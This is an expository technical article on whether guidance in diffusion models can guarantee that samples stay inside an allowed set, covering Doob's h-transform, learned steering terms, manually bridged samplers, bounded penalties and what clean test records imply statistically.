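# Can Guidance Guarantee That a Diffusion Model's Outputs Stay Within a Restricted Set?

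## What does a guided diffusion sampler do, and what would count as a guarantee?

Diffusion models are machine-learning models that generate images, sound, molecular structures and other data by starting from random noise and removing it in many small steps. At each step, guidance adds a term to the model's own correction that steers the sample towards something wanted, such as a picture of a corgi, or away from something unwanted, such as nudity. This is enough for many uses, but some outputs must stay within strict limits. A robot's planned path must not pass through a wall, and the operator of an image service may want certain pictures never to appear. Whether guidance can guarantee such limits depends on the details of the sampler, the step-by-step procedure that turns noise into an output. It also depends on what "guarantee" means, since people use the word for claims of very different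 strength.

### Adding noise and removing it

Training starts at the other end, with clean data. Let $y_0$ be a data point, for instance an image written as a long list of pixel values. The forward process gradually buries it in noise. In the form that Benton, De Bortoli and colleagues (2023), in *Nearly d-Linear Convergence Bounds for Diffusion Models via Stochastic Localization*, and many later theorists use, it is

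$$dy_t = -y_t\,dt + \sqrt{2}\,dW_t, \qquad 0 \le t \le T,$$

where $W_t$ is Brownian motion, the continuous-time version of a random walk. The first term shrinks the data towards zero and the second adds Gaussian noise. The equation has an explicit solution: $y_t$ has the same distribution as $e^{-t}y_0 + \sigma_t w$, where $w$ is standard Gaussian noise and $\sigma_t^2 = 1 - e^{-2t}$. At $t = 5$ the original has shrunk to 0.7% of its size, and what remains is very nearly pure noise.

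Write $p_t$ for the probability density of the noised data at time $t$. The score is the gradient of its logarithm, $\nabla \log p_t(x)$. At each noisy state $x$ it points in the direction in which the noised data become more probable fastest. It also has a more concrete reading, because

$$\nabla \log p_t(x) = \frac{e^{-t} m_t(x) - x}{\sigma_t^2},$$

where $m_t(x)$ is the posterior mean, the average of all the clean data points that could have produced $x$, weighted by how likely each is. To know the score is therefore to know the best average guess at the clean data, and vice versa.

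Nobody knows $p_t$ for real images, so a neural network has to learn the score from examples. The trainer adds noise of a known size to a clean example and adjusts the network to predict that noise. With sufficient data and model capacity, the best possible predictor gives exactly the score (Song, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2020, *Score-Based Generative Modeling through Stochastic Differential Equations*).

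The score is all that one needs to run the noising backwards. Song and colleagues build on a result from 1982 by Brian Anderson: the time-reversal of a diffusion process is again a diffusion process, with the score in its drift. This gives the stochastic sampler, usually called DDPM after the paper by Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*. Its clock runs from 0 (noise) to $T$ (clean data), so at sampler time $t$ the relevant noise level is $T-t$:

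$$dx_t = \big(x_t + 2\nabla \log p_{T-t}(x_t)\big)\,dt + \sqrt{2}\,dB_t,$$

with $B_t$ a fresh Brownian motion. The deterministic sampler, DDIM, comes from Song, Meng and Ermon (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Implicit Models*. In continuous time it uses half as much of the score and adds no noise after the start:

$$dx_t = \big(x_t + \nabla \log p_{T-t}(x_t)\big)\,dt.$$

The two equations produce quite different individual paths, but at every moment both samplers have the same distribution over states. It is the forward process's distribution at the matching noise level, so in the ideal case both samplers end with the data distribution.

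A computer cannot follow either equation exactly, so it approximates the path in steps. Ho and colleagues took 1,000 steps per image. Song, Meng and Ermon report that generating 50,000 images of 32 by 32 pixels at that rate took about 20 hours on one graphics card. DDIM became popular largely because it takes fewer, longer steps and still produces good images, in a tenth to a fiftieth of the computing time.

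### Where the steering term enters

Suppose the user wants samples that satisfy a condition $c$, such as "the picture shows a corgi". By Bayes' rule, the score of the noised data that satisfy $c$ splits into two parts:

$$\nabla \log p_t(x \mid c) = \nabla \log p_t(x) + \nabla \log p_t(c \mid x).$$

The first part is the ordinary score. The second is the steering term, $g_t(x)$ for short. It points in the direction in which the condition becomes more probable, given the current noisy state. Guidance multiplies it by a guidance strength $\gamma$ and adds it to the score wherever the score appears. The deterministic sampler becomes

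$$dx_t = \big(x_t + \nabla \log p_{T-t}(x_t) + \gamma\, g_{T-t}(x_t)\big)\,dt,$$

and in the stochastic sampler the steering term enters with the factor $2\gamma$. At $\gamma = 0$ there is no steering. At $\gamma = 1$ the ideal process produces exactly the data distribution restricted to $c$. Practitioners often choose $\gamma > 1$, which gives up that target in exchange for samples that fit the condition more strongly. When $c$ is the event that the final output lies in some permitted set, $p_{T-t}(c \mid x)$ is the h-function, the probability that the unsteered process will end in that set from the current state.

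In a program, the equation turns into a finite update. Cao, Wu and Chandramoorthy (2026), in *On the Robustness of Distribution Support under Diffusion Guidance*, write one deterministic step of length $\Delta$ as

$$x_{k+1} = e^{\Delta} x_k + (e^{\Delta} - 1)\big[\nabla \log p(x_k) + \gamma \nabla \log p(c \mid x_k)\big],$$

with both gradients taken at the current noise level. Their stochastic version doubles the bracket and adds Gaussian noise of variance $e^{2\Delta}-1$. The formula evaluates both gradients once, at the start of the step, and holds them fixed until the next. It is a sum of vectors. No part of it rules out any value of $x_{k+1}$, so if the outputs stay inside some boundary, it is because the gradients happen to be large enough and correct enough near that boundary.

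There are two common ways to obtain the steering term. In the first, classifier guidance, a separate classifier estimates $p_t(c \mid x)$. The modern form of this method comes from *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis* (Dhariwal and Nichol, 2021). The classifier is trained on images with the same noise as the diffusion model's training images, because it has to classify partly denoised images. At each step the sampler computes the gradient of the classifier's log-probability with respect to the image. This gradient shifts the mean of the next Gaussian step in the stochastic sampler and changes the predicted noise in DDIM. The shift is an approximation, because the exact conditional step would multiply the density of the Gaussian step by the classifier's probability. Dhariwal and Nichol replace the logarithm of that probability with its linear approximation at the mean, which they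 justify in the limit of infinitely many steps.

One of their early observations bears directly on guarantees. With an unconditional model of ImageNet (a large collection of labelled photographs) and a gradient scale of 1, the classifier gave the finished images a probability of around 50% for the desired class, but on inspection the images did not show that class. Larger scales fixed this and raised the classifier's probabilities to nearly 100%. In the ideal theory, a scale of 1 is the setting that yields the right conditional distribution, so the mismatch must have come from the approximations. The result also shows that the classifier used for steering is a poor check on whether the steering worked.

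Classifier-free guidance dispenses with the extra classifier. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, train a single network to predict the score both with and without the condition, by randomly replacing the label with an empty one during training. When sampling, they use

$$s(x) + \gamma\,[\,s(x, c) - s(x)\,],$$

where $s(x,c)$ and $s(x)$ are the two learned scores. If both were exact, the bracket would equal $\nabla \log p_t(c \mid x)$. Since they are outputs of an unconstrained network, Ho and Salimans point out, the bracket is in general not the gradient of any classifier at all. A theorem about the true steering term therefore carries over to classifier-free guidance only as far as the bracket comes close to it.

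Published guidance strengths follow different conventions. Ho and Salimans use a weight $w$ with $\gamma = 1 + w$, so their $w = 0$ gives ordinary conditional sampling, not unconditional sampling. The same shift applies when adding a classifier's gradient to a model that already receives the label.

### How a real run departs from the ideal

The equations above assume exact functions and continuous time. In practice the network only estimates the score. The steering term is also an estimate, and it has an extra weakness because training measures its error on noised data, whereas a steered run, as Cao and colleagues stress, visits states with a different distribution. The sampler starts from standard Gaussian noise instead of the true $p_T$, though this error fades exponentially as $T$ grows. Using a finite number of steps adds discretisation error. Most samplers also stop a short time $\delta$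 before the end, because the score can grow without limit as the last noise disappears.

For the unguided stochastic sampler, Benton and colleagues separate these errors in a single bound. Let $\varepsilon^2$ be the average squared error of the score along the run, $D$ the number of dimensions of the data, $N$ the number of steps and $\kappa$ a number that controls the largest step. Then

$$\mathrm{KL}(p_\delta \,\|\, \text{output}) \;\le\; C\,\big(\varepsilon^2 + \kappa^2 D N + \kappa D T + D e^{-2T}\big),$$

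where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is a measure of mismatch that is zero only when two distributions agree. The first term comes from the learned score, the middle two from the finite steps and the last from the Gaussian start. The bound does not include a learned steering term, and the constant $C$ has no stated value, so one cannot read a number off it.

Early stopping is missing from the right-hand side for another reason, which is that the theorem compares the output with $p_\delta$, the data with a little noise still on them, rather than with the clean data. Benton and colleagues call this acceptable because the two distributions are close in Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one would have to move the points of one distribution to turn it into the other. That is fair for most purposes, but not obviously for confinement to a set, as a small example shows.

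### An allowed set in the plane, and one among images

The allowed set $S$ contains every output the user would accept, and the excluded region is everything else. Only the final output has to lie in $S$, and the intermediate states, which are mostly noise, may lie anywhere.

In a geometric test problem from Cao and colleagues, the data fill three separate discs in the plane, a third of the data in each, and guidance aims at the disc with centre (0.2, 3) and radius 1.2. That disc is $S$, and the rest of the plane, including the other two discs, is excluded. Even with an exact score, an exact steering term, $\gamma = 1$ and infinitely fine steps, a sampler that stops at $\delta = 0.001$, the value in their experiments, produces outputs that still carry Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of about 0.045. For a uniform distribution on a disc of radius $r$, noise of small standard deviation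 $\sigma$ moves a fraction of roughly $(2/r)\,\sigma/\sqrt{2\pi}$ of the points across the edge, which here is 3%. Nearly all of these points are outside $S$ by less than 0.1, which would hardly show in a plot.

Some samplers avoid this problem. Ho and colleagues add no noise in the last step and output the network's prediction of the clean image. Whether that prediction lies in $S$ depends on the network and on the shape of $S$.

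With images, the set is harder to write down. A developer might take a detector, a classifier that decides whether a finished picture contains restricted content, and define $S$ as all images to which it assigns a nudity score below 0.5. This fits the general theory in *Conditional Diffusion Guidance under Hard Constraint* (Guo, Tang and Xu, 2026), which allows the condition to be a statement about some function of the output, such as a detector's score. In a latent diffusion model, which samples a compressed code that a decoder turns into an image, the function is the decoder followed by the detector. Any guarantee about this $S$ applies to the detector's classifications, and how well these match what a person would call nudity has to be tested separately.

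### Four claims that pass for guarantees

The strongest claim is that every output lies in the set, meaning that the violation probability, the probability that a final output $X$ lies outside $S$, is exactly zero. Guo and colleagues accordingly define a hard constraint as one that samples satisfy "with probability one". If $S$ is closed (it contains its own boundary), the claim holds exactly when the support of the output distribution, the smallest closed set that carries all its probability, lies inside $S$. A sampler can easily lose this guarantee. Song, Meng and Ermon add a little Gaussian noise in the last step of their general model so that it is "supported everywhere". After such a step, every excluded region with positive volume has positive probability, whatever finite amount of steering came before.

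A weaker claim is that the probability of a violation is at most some small number, such as one in 10,000. This would be enough for many applications, provided that the bound follows from assumptions someone has checked. The bound applies to each output separately, so a service that produces a million images should expect up to 100 violations.

Some theorems establish instead that outputs come arbitrarily close to the set. Cao and colleagues prove that, under assumptions that include exact scores and an exact steering term, the distance between the sample and the target set tends to zero as the sampler's time approaches $T$. A real run stops before $T$, when the sample may still be slightly outside the set, so this result does not bound the probability of a violation. Closeness does guarantee that every output lies in $S$ if one can prove that outputs lie within an explicit distance $r$ of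 a smaller set and that every point within $r$ of that smaller set belongs to $S$. This requires a value of $r$ for the actual run, which a limit does not supply, and a steering term directed at the smaller set. It also requires a set for which a margin makes sense. A robot can keep ten centimetres from a wall, but it is much less clear what a margin around "no nudity" would be.

Finally, developers report seeing no violations in $n$ trials. This is a measurement, not a theorem, but it applies to the sampler as it was actually run, with all its errors included.

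### What closeness to a good distribution implies

Most theory about samplers has the form "the output distribution is close to the ideal one". Whether this limits violations depends on the notion of closeness. The total variation distance between two distributions $P$ and $Q$ is the largest difference between the probabilities that they give to the same event:

$$d = \sup_A |P(A) - Q(A)|.$$

Let $Q$ be an ideal distribution that lives wholly in $S$, and let $P$ be the distribution of the actual outputs. Choose as the event $A$ the excluded region. Then $Q(A) = 0$, so

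$$P(\text{output outside } S) = |P(A) - Q(A)| \le d.$$

A total variation distance of $d = 0.01$ thus caps the violation probability at 1%. If the ideal distribution places a fraction $q$ of its probability outside the set, as the early-stopped process on the disc does with $q$ of about 3%, the cap becomes $q + d$. A bound on the KL divergence also gives a cap, through Pinsker's inequality, $d \le \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2}$, but because of the square root, guaranteeing $d \le 0.01$ this way requires a divergence of at most 0.0002. The cap can also be very loose. A sampler that always returned the centre of the disc would never violate the constraint, but its total variation distance from the uniform distribution on the disc would be 1, the largest possible value.

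Wasserstein distance gives no such cap on the violation probability. Let $Q$ be uniform on the circle that bounds the disc, so that all of it lies in $S$, and let $P$ be uniform on the concentric circle whose radius is larger by 0.001. Moving each point of $Q$ outward by 0.001 produces $P$, so the Wasserstein distance is at most 0.001, yet every output of $P$ is a violation. Shrinking the gap between the circles brings the distance arbitrarily close to zero, but the violation probability stays at 1.

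A small Wasserstein distance does limit how far outside $S$ the outputs stray. If the Wasserstein-2 distance (the root-mean-square version) between the output distribution and some distribution supported on $S$ is $W$, then by Chebyshev's inequality the probability that an output lies more than $r$ away from $S$ is at most $W^2/r^2$. With $W = 0.01$ and $r = 0.1$, this bound is 1%. So a Wasserstein bound is a claim about closeness, and it limits the probability of a violation only if outputs within some margin of $S$ don't count as violations.

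Guo and colleagues prove both total variation and Wasserstein bounds for their steered sampler. They consider Wasserstein distance more suitable for constrained generation because their total variation bound grows in proportion to $1/\rho$, where $\rho$ is a lower limit on the share of the original data that lies in $S$, and so becomes weak when allowed outputs are rare. The Wasserstein bound does not have this factor, which is an advantage if the aim is a realistic sample of rare events, but it needs much stronger assumptions. For someone who only wants to know whether outputs stay in $S$, the total variation bound is the relevant one, even when it is weak.

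### What a clean test record implies

Suppose that a developer draws $n$ independent outputs and finds no violation. If the true violation probability is $p$, the chance of such a clean record is $(1-p)^n$. The largest $p$ that remains compatible with it at 95% confidence solves

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad \text{so} \qquad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n},$$

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly $-3$. For $n = 500$ this gives 0.6%. A sampler with no violations in 500 trials may thus still produce about six per thousand, or 6,000 in a million images. To support a claim of less than one in 10,000, the developer would need about 30,000 trials without a single violation.

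Even this assumes that the trials resemble later use. The average violation rate over ordinary prompts is little evidence of the rate among users who search for prompts that fail. The limit of $3/n$ no longer holds if the developer tuned the guidance strength on the same test outputs. It also assumes that the detector catches every violation. If the detector misses one in five, the limit for 500 trials rises from 0.6% to 0.75%.

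## Can a steering term confine outputs exactly in continuous time?

If a stochastic sampler runs in continuous time with exactly the right steering term, its outputs lie in the allowed set with probability one. This can be proved for the ideal sampler, whereas testing can never show that the violation probability is exactly zero. The steering term comes from Doob's h-transform, which is decades older than diffusion models. The term grows without bound near the end of the run, which makes the confinement exact but also makes the term hard to learn.

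### How a condition on the output becomes a push

Let $Y_t$ be the state of the unsteered stochastic sampler at sampler time $t$. In symbols, the h-function for the allowed set $S$ is

$$h(t,y) = P(Y_T \in S \mid Y_t = y).$$

At time $T$ it equals 1 inside $S$ and 0 outside.

A random walk shows how such a function can confine a process. In the tutorial *Doob’s h-Transform and Conditional Markov Chains* (2026), a walker on the whole numbers steps up with probability $p$ and down with probability $q$, and must never reach zero. If $p = 2/3$, the probability of never reaching zero from position $x$ is $h(x) = 1 - (1/2)^x$, which is 1/2 at position 1 and 3/4 at position 2. Conditioning the walk multiplies the probability of each step by $h$ at the destination and divides it by $h$ at the present position. From position 2, the probability of a step down falls from 1/3 to 2/9. From position 1,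 it falls to zero because $h(0) = 0$, and the step up becomes certain.

Guo and colleagues derive the same rule for a diffusion sampler from Bayes' rule. For a later state $y'$, a time $s$ ahead,

$$P(Y_{t+s} = y' \mid Y_t = y,\ Y_T \in S) = \frac{h(t+s,y')}{h(t,y)}\; P(Y_{t+s} = y' \mid Y_t = y).$$

The numerator contains only $h(t+s,y')$ because, given the sampler's state at $t+s$, its endpoint does not depend on its earlier path.

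To turn this into a steering term, write the unsteered sampler as $dY_t = f(t,Y_t)\,dt + g(t)\,dB_t$. Here $f$ is the drift, including the learned score, and the number $g(t)$ sets the size of the noise. (It is unrelated to the $g_t(x)$ that stood for the steering term earlier.) Over a short time $s$, the next state is Gaussian with mean $y + f s$ and variance $g(t)^2 s$. Over such a short distance $\log h$ is nearly linear, so the ratio in Bayes' rule is close to $\exp\big(\nabla \log h \cdot (y'-y)\big)$. Multiplying a Gaussian density by the exponential of a linear function leaves its width alone and shifts its mean by the variance times the slope, which here is $g(t)^2 s\,\nabla \log h$. Dividing by $s$ gives the extra drift:

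$$dY_t = \big(f(t,Y_t) + g(t)^2\,\nabla \log h(t,Y_t)\big)\,dt + g(t)\,dB_t.$$

Classifier guidance uses the linear approximation, whose error disappears in continuous time. For the standard process, where $g(t)^2 = 2$, the extra drift is the ordinary steering term with $\gamma = 1$ and the condition "the output lies in $S$".

Proposition 3.1 of Guo and colleagues makes this precise. Suppose that the unsteered sampler ends in $S$ with positive probability. Start the steered equation from the reweighted noise distribution

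$$\nu_0^S(dy) = \frac{h(0,y)}{P(Y_T \in S)}\; p_{\text{noise}}(dy),$$

where $p_{\text{noise}}$ is the distribution from which the unsteered sampler starts. The final state then has exactly the distribution that the unsteered sampler's outputs have when they happen to lie in $S$. It is the distribution one would get by running the unsteered sampler repeatedly and discarding every output outside $S$.

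The set $S$ can be any Borel set that the sampler reaches with positive probability. Borel sets include practically every set one could describe, even nonconvex or disconnected ones. The h-function accounts for the shape of $S$ by averaging over all the ways a path could end there.

All the probabilities in the proposition are those of the pretrained sampler, including any errors in its learned score. In this ideal setting, if $h$ is the h-function of that same imperfect sampler, a poor score can change which members of $S$ appear and how often, but it cannot produce an output outside $S$.

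The starting distribution has a similarly limited effect. Guo and colleagues' algorithms start from ordinary noise instead of $\nu_0^S$. If $h$ is exact, the steered process still ends in $S$ from every starting state, but the proportions of the outputs change. Suppose that a Brownian motion starts at 0 or 1 with equal probability and has to end above 1 after one unit of time. Without steering, it has a 16% chance of doing so from 0 and a 50% chance from 1, so the correct reweighting starts 76% of runs at 1. Without reweighting, every steered path still ends above 1, but too many start at 0 and finish only just above 1.

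Each path of the deterministic sampler has only one possible ending, so its own h-function is 0 or 1 everywhere and the gradient gives no direction for steering. One can still steer it with the stochastic sampler's h-function, using half the stochastic sampler's steering term, $\tfrac12 g(t)^2\,\nabla \log h$. Guo and colleagues prove that this reproduces the right distribution at every time when both the score and $h$ are exact. Their proof depends on the density of the noised data at each time, so an error in the score can undermine confinement, although it does not for the stochastic sampler.

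### What the push looks like near a boundary

The simplest example has one dimension and a known $h$. Let the unsteered process be a Brownian motion that starts at 0 and runs for one unit of time, and let $S$ be everything above 1. From position $y$ at time $t$, the remaining displacement is Gaussian with standard deviation $\sqrt{1-t}$, so

$$h(t,y) = \Phi(z), \qquad z = \frac{y-1}{\sqrt{1-t}}, \qquad \nabla \log h(t,y) = \frac{\varphi(z)}{\Phi(z)\,\sqrt{1-t}},$$

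where $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function and $\varphi$ its density. At the start, $h$ is 16%. The push at three positions develops as follows.

| Time $t$ | Push at $y = 0.9$ (outside) | Push at $y = 1$ (boundary) | Push at $y = 1.1$ (inside) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| 0.9 | 3.2 | 2.5 | 1.9 |
| 0.99 | 15.3 | 8.0 | 2.9 |
| 0.999 | 109 | 25 | 0.09 |
| 0.9999 | 1,010 | 80 | practically 0 |

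At first the push hardly depends on the position, because the remaining noise is much larger than the distances between these points. By $t = 0.99$ the push is five times as strong at 0.9 as at 1.1. After that, the push inside $S$ fades, because a path at 1.1 is very unlikely to fall back below 1. The push outside grows roughly as $(1-y)/(1-t)$, the speed needed to reach $S$ in the remaining time.

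A bounded push cannot confine outputs exactly. In a remaining time $s$, noise moves the path by about $\sqrt{s}$, while a push of at most $C$ moves it by at most $Cs$, which is the smaller distance once $s$ is small enough. With $C = 100$ and $s = 0.0001$, both distances are 0.01, so a path that is at 1 at that moment ends below 1 with a probability of at least 16%. This lower bound rises towards 50% as $s$ shrinks. Raising the cap only delays the point at which the noise exceeds the push.

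The unbounded push also complicates the proof. Girsanov's theorem, the standard result on how changing the drift changes the probabilities of paths, does not apply directly up to time $T$ when the drift is unbounded. Guo and colleagues therefore apply it up to $T - \varepsilon$ and then let $\varepsilon$ go to zero. Along almost every unsteered path, $h(t,Y_t)$ tends to 1 if the path ends in $S$ and to 0 if it does not, and the steering leaves only the paths that end in $S$. The exact guarantee is therefore for the limit at $T$ and does not extend to a sampler that stops early or takes steps of finite length.

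### Learning the h-function from finished samples

For images there is no formula for $h$, so it has to come from data. Guo and colleagues start with a simple regression. They run the pretrained sampler without steering, keep the whole path, and label the path 1 if its final output lies in $S$ and 0 otherwise. A network $\ell(t,y)$ then learns to predict this label from the intermediate states by minimising

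$$\mathbb{E}\left[\int_0^T \big(\ell(t,Y_t) - \mathbf{1}(Y_T \in S)\big)^2\,dt\right].$$

The prediction that minimizes expected squared error for a 0-or-1 label is the probability that the label is 1, which is $h(t,y)$. This squared error is the martingale loss. Along unsteered paths, $h(t,Y_t)$ is a martingale, meaning that its expected future value always equals its present value.

The steering term requires $\nabla \log h = \nabla h / h$, however, and a good estimate of $h$ can give a poor estimate of this ratio. One reason is that two functions can be close in value but have very different slopes. *Inference-Time Alignment for Diffusion Models via Variationally Stable Doob's Matching* (Chang, Duan and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with $\sin(nx)/n$. For $n = 100$, the function stays within 0.01 of zero, but its slope swings between $-1$ and 1. If a network's error has this form,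 it adds very little to the regression loss but makes the steering term change direction every few hundredths of a unit.

The other reason is the division by $h$, which makes the push most sensitive to errors where $h$ is small, and that is where a path is about to miss $S$. In the half-line example at $t = 0.99$ and $y = 0.7$, $h$ is 0.00135 and the correct push is 32.8. Suppose an estimate of $h$ has the right slope everywhere but is too high by 0.01. That would be an excellent fit by most standards, but it gives a push of 3.9, less than an eighth of the correct value.

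Guo and colleagues deal with the slope by training a second network on a covariation loss. Over a short time $\delta$, noise moves coordinate $k$ of the state by a random amount with variance $g(t)^2\delta$, and $h$ changes by roughly the slope times the displacement. Multiplying the two changes and dividing by the variance gives a quantity whose average is the slope:

$$\frac{\big(h(t+\delta,Y_{t+\delta}) - h(t,Y_t)\big)\big(Y^k_{t+\delta} - Y^k_t\big)}{g(t)^2\,\delta} \;\approx\; \partial_k h(t,Y_t) \quad \text{on average}.$$

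The second network learns to predict this quantity from the state, using the first network in place of the unknown $h$. The sampler then divides the second network's output by the first's. In Guo and colleagues' toy examples, this brought the outputs closer to the target distribution, but the sampler still divides by a small number, and errors in the first network carry over into the second.

Chang and colleagues instead use a single network and add a small multiple of its average squared slope to the regression loss. For a fixed multiple, a network with nearly minimal loss is then close, in both value and slope, to the function that minimises the loss. This penalty biases the network towards flat functions, and their bound on the bias involves the second derivatives of $h$. For a sharp yes-or-no condition, these derivatives grow without limit near the edge of $S$ as the noise disappears,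 so the method is least suited to the region that determines whether outputs stay in $S$.

Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Training-Free Adaptation of Diffusion Models via Doob's h-Transform*, avoid training altogether. At each step, they estimate $h$ by running the pretrained sampler to the end many times from the current state and counting how many outputs satisfy the condition. They estimate the slope from the directions of the successful runs' first steps. This too requires only a yes-or-no answer for each finished output. To stop the ratio from growing too large, they set a minimum for the denominator. In the half-line example at $t = 0.99$ and $y = 0.7$, a batch of 100 trial runs has an 87% chance of containing no successes. The estimated slope and the push are then both zero, although the correct push is 32.8. A process with an estimated push may reach that state, although an exactly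 steered process rarely would.

### Building the growth in by hand

Another approach is to specify a steering term that grows as the end time $T$ approaches, and learn the rest of the drift in training. A process that ends in a given set with probability one is called a bridge to that set. The best-known example is the Brownian bridge, which ends at a single point $z$ because its drift is $(z-y)/(T-t)$, where $y$ is the current state.

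*Diffusion-based Molecule Generation with Informative Prior Bridges* (Wu, Gong and colleagues, 2022) gives general conditions under which a hand-designed drift produces a bridge. The drift has to point downhill on a function that is zero on $S$ and positive elsewhere, and its strength has to rise to infinity fast enough to dominate both the noise and the other drift terms. The average squared slope of the function also has to be at least as large as its average value, a Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition that keeps the slope from fading while the process is still outside $S$.

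Manually bridged models, which come from Naderiparizi, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Generative Modeling with Manually Bridged Diffusion Models*, keep the growing push but drop most of these conditions. The designer supplies a distance function $\ell(x)$ that is zero exactly on $S$, and a weight $\lambda(t)$ that is close to zero at the start of sampling and tends to infinity at the end. The score then becomes

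$$s(x,t) - \lambda(t)\,\nabla \ell(x).$$

If $s$ is the score of a density $p_t$, this sum is the score of a density proportional to $p_t(x)\,e^{-\lambda(t)\ell(x)}$. As the weight $\lambda(t)$ grows, the exponential factor tends to zero at every point outside $S$, while the normalizing constant stays above a fixed positive number. Naderiparizi and colleagues conclude that these densities end with all their probability in $S$.

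However, a sampler that uses these scores need not follow that sequence of densities. The h-transform also multiplies the density at each time by a factor, $h$, but $h$ changes over time in exactly the way needed for the steered process to follow the resulting densities. The factor $e^{-\lambda(t)\ell(x)}$ generally doesn't meet this requirement, so Naderiparizi and colleagues state that they have no guarantee that the sampler ends in $S$. They expect a trained model to come close, because its network learns with the push in place, from data that all lie in $S$, and can compensate for the mismatch.

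The hand-made push does work in the half-line example. In a two-dimensional test, Naderiparizi and colleagues take $\ell$ to be the squared distance to $S$ and the weight to be one over the remaining noise variance. With the same choices here, the push is $2(1-y)/(1-t)$ below 1 and zero above 1. At $t = 0.99$ and $y = 0.9$, the push is 20, compared with 15.3 for the h-transform. The drift is never smaller than that of a Brownian bridge to 1, so with the same noise the path never falls below that bridge and cannot end below 1. However, the outputs do not follow the conditional distribution, and training has to correct this.

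More complicated sets can break the argument. *BridgeGuard* (Qiu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) applies manual bridges to the planned paths of self-driving cars, using a distance function that is positive inside each obstacle and zero outside. This function is nearly flat in the middle of an obstacle. Halfway from the centre to the edge along an axis, its slope is about 250 times weaker than at the edge. The steering term therefore barely moves a plan that runs through the middle of a lorry until the term's weight is enormous. Qiu and colleagues prove that the final path is collision-free with probability one if the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition holds on average and the weight dominates the other terms near the end. They assume these conditions without verifying them for real traffic. The theorem covers only the ideal continuous-time process, not their actual planner, which has a learned distance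 function and a finite weight. On a simulated driving benchmark, the planner raised the success rate of one existing system from 58.2% to 74.1%.

In the largest test by Naderiparizi and colleagues, a model places up to 25 vehicles on a road map, and a scene counts as a violation if vehicles overlap or leave the road. The standard diffusion model produced violations in 23% of scenes, although its training data contained none. Giving the network the gradient of the distance function as an extra input, without the push, did not help; the rate was 24.5%. Training with the growing push added to the score reduced the rate to 0.25%, and combining the push with the extra input reduced it to 0.10%. Adding the same push to the standard model without retraining left no violations in the test, but the resulting distribution fitted real scenes considerably worse.

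They also trained models to generate animal pictures that satisfy 100 secret linear constraints, which serve as a watermark. One version with the growing push had no violations among 15,804 images, while the version with the extra input violated the constraints in 0.02% of images, or about three. By the $3/n$ rule, finding no violations is also compatible with a rate of about 0.02%, so it is not evidence that the first version is safer. Naderiparizi and colleagues report that the method still needs a fair amount of tuning, particularly of the step schedule, the lowest noise level and the scale of the push.

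These methods require different knowledge of $S$. The exact h-transform needs the probability of ending in $S$ from any state, which has a formula only for simple processes and sets. The learned version needs only a yes-or-no label for each finished output, so a nudity detector would suffice. But the unsteered sampler has to produce both labels reasonably often. If one output in 10,000 lies in $S$, nearly all the training labels are zero. A manual bridge needs training data that lie in $S$ and a distance function with a useful gradient at every noisy state the sampler visits. Such a function is easy to write for vehicles on a map. For images, the amount by which a detector's score exceeds its threshold would meet the formal definition, but its gradient may not be useful while the image is still mostly noise.

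### Why a bounded penalty leaves some violations

Many steering methods use a reward or a penalty with a fixed maximum. In the ideal case, the output distribution is then the original one multiplied by $e^{r(x)}$, where $r$ is the reward. Suppose that $r$ is 0 inside $S$ and $-c$ outside, and that the unsteered sampler ends in $S$ with probability $a$. Even with a perfect steering term, the violation probability is

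$$\frac{(1-a)\,e^{-c}}{a + (1-a)\,e^{-c}}.$$

In the half-line example, where $a$ is 16%, the probability of an output outside the set falls from 84% without a penalty to 3.4% at $c = 5$ and 0.024% at $c = 10$. This may be low enough for some applications, but it is never zero for a finite $c$.

The same holds for any bounded steering term, as long as the sampler keeps adding noise. By Girsanov's theorem, a bounded change of drift can make an event more or less probable, but it cannot reduce a positive probability to zero. If the unsteered sampler sometimes ends outside $S$, so does the steered one. A neural network with bounded outputs, used directly as the steering term, therefore cannot keep every sample inside $S$, however well it is trained.

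The theorem also suggests a remedy, because a bounded change cannot turn a zero probability into a positive one either. Wu and colleagues use this to add physical forces between atoms to a Brownian bridge while keeping its endpoint. *Let us Build Bridges* (2022) extends the idea to sets. For an interval, or a box made of intervals, the exact push has a formula like the one for the half-line. If the sampler combines this formula with a bounded network that learns the data, the ideal process still ends in the box with probability one, whatever the network's weights. For a single endpoint, *Control Consistency Losses for Diffusion Bridges* (2025) proves that the Brownian-bridge drift accounts for all of the unbounded growth in the exact steering term. The network then has to learn only the remainder, which is locally bounded and which a network can represent. No such formula is available for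 a set defined by a detector.

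## Does ordinary guidance keep samples in the target set when it is made stronger?

If the allowed set $S$ contains all the data of one class and none of the others, the steering term at $\gamma = 1$ is the one from the h-transform, and the ideal stochastic sampler ends in $S$ with probability one. Practitioners usually choose a larger $\gamma$, which can carry the sample through $S$ and out on the far side, because the steering term keeps pushing the sample away from the other classes even after it reaches $S$.

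### What stronger guidance samples from

At a fixed noise level, the guided score is

$$\gamma\,\nabla \log p_t(x \mid c) + (1-\gamma)\,\nabla \log p_t(x),$$

which is the score of a density proportional to $p_t(x \mid c)^{\gamma}\,p_t(x)^{1-\gamma}$. For $\gamma > 1$, this is a sharpened version of the conditional distribution. A common belief was that the outputs therefore follow the sharpened distribution of the clean data, $p_0(x \mid c)^{\gamma}\,p_0(x)^{1-\gamma}$. Bradley and Nakkiran (2024), in *Classifier-Free Guidance is a Predictor-Corrector*, disproved this. A diffusion sampler works correctly only if the densities at all noise levels come from adding noise to the same clean distribution. The sharpened densities do not, because sharpening noised data gives a different result from adding noise to sharpened data.

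The counterexample uses one-dimensional Gaussians centred on zero, with variance 2 for all the data and 1 for the wanted class. The deterministic sampler divides its starting point by $2^{(\gamma-1)/2}$, so its outputs have variance $2^{1-\gamma}$. The stochastic sampler's outputs have variance $(2 - 2^{2-2\gamma})/(2\gamma-1)$, and the sharpened distribution has variance $2/(\gamma+1)$.

| Guidance strength $\gamma$ | Variance of the sharpened distribution | Stochastic sampler | Deterministic sampler |
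|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.39 | 0.25 |
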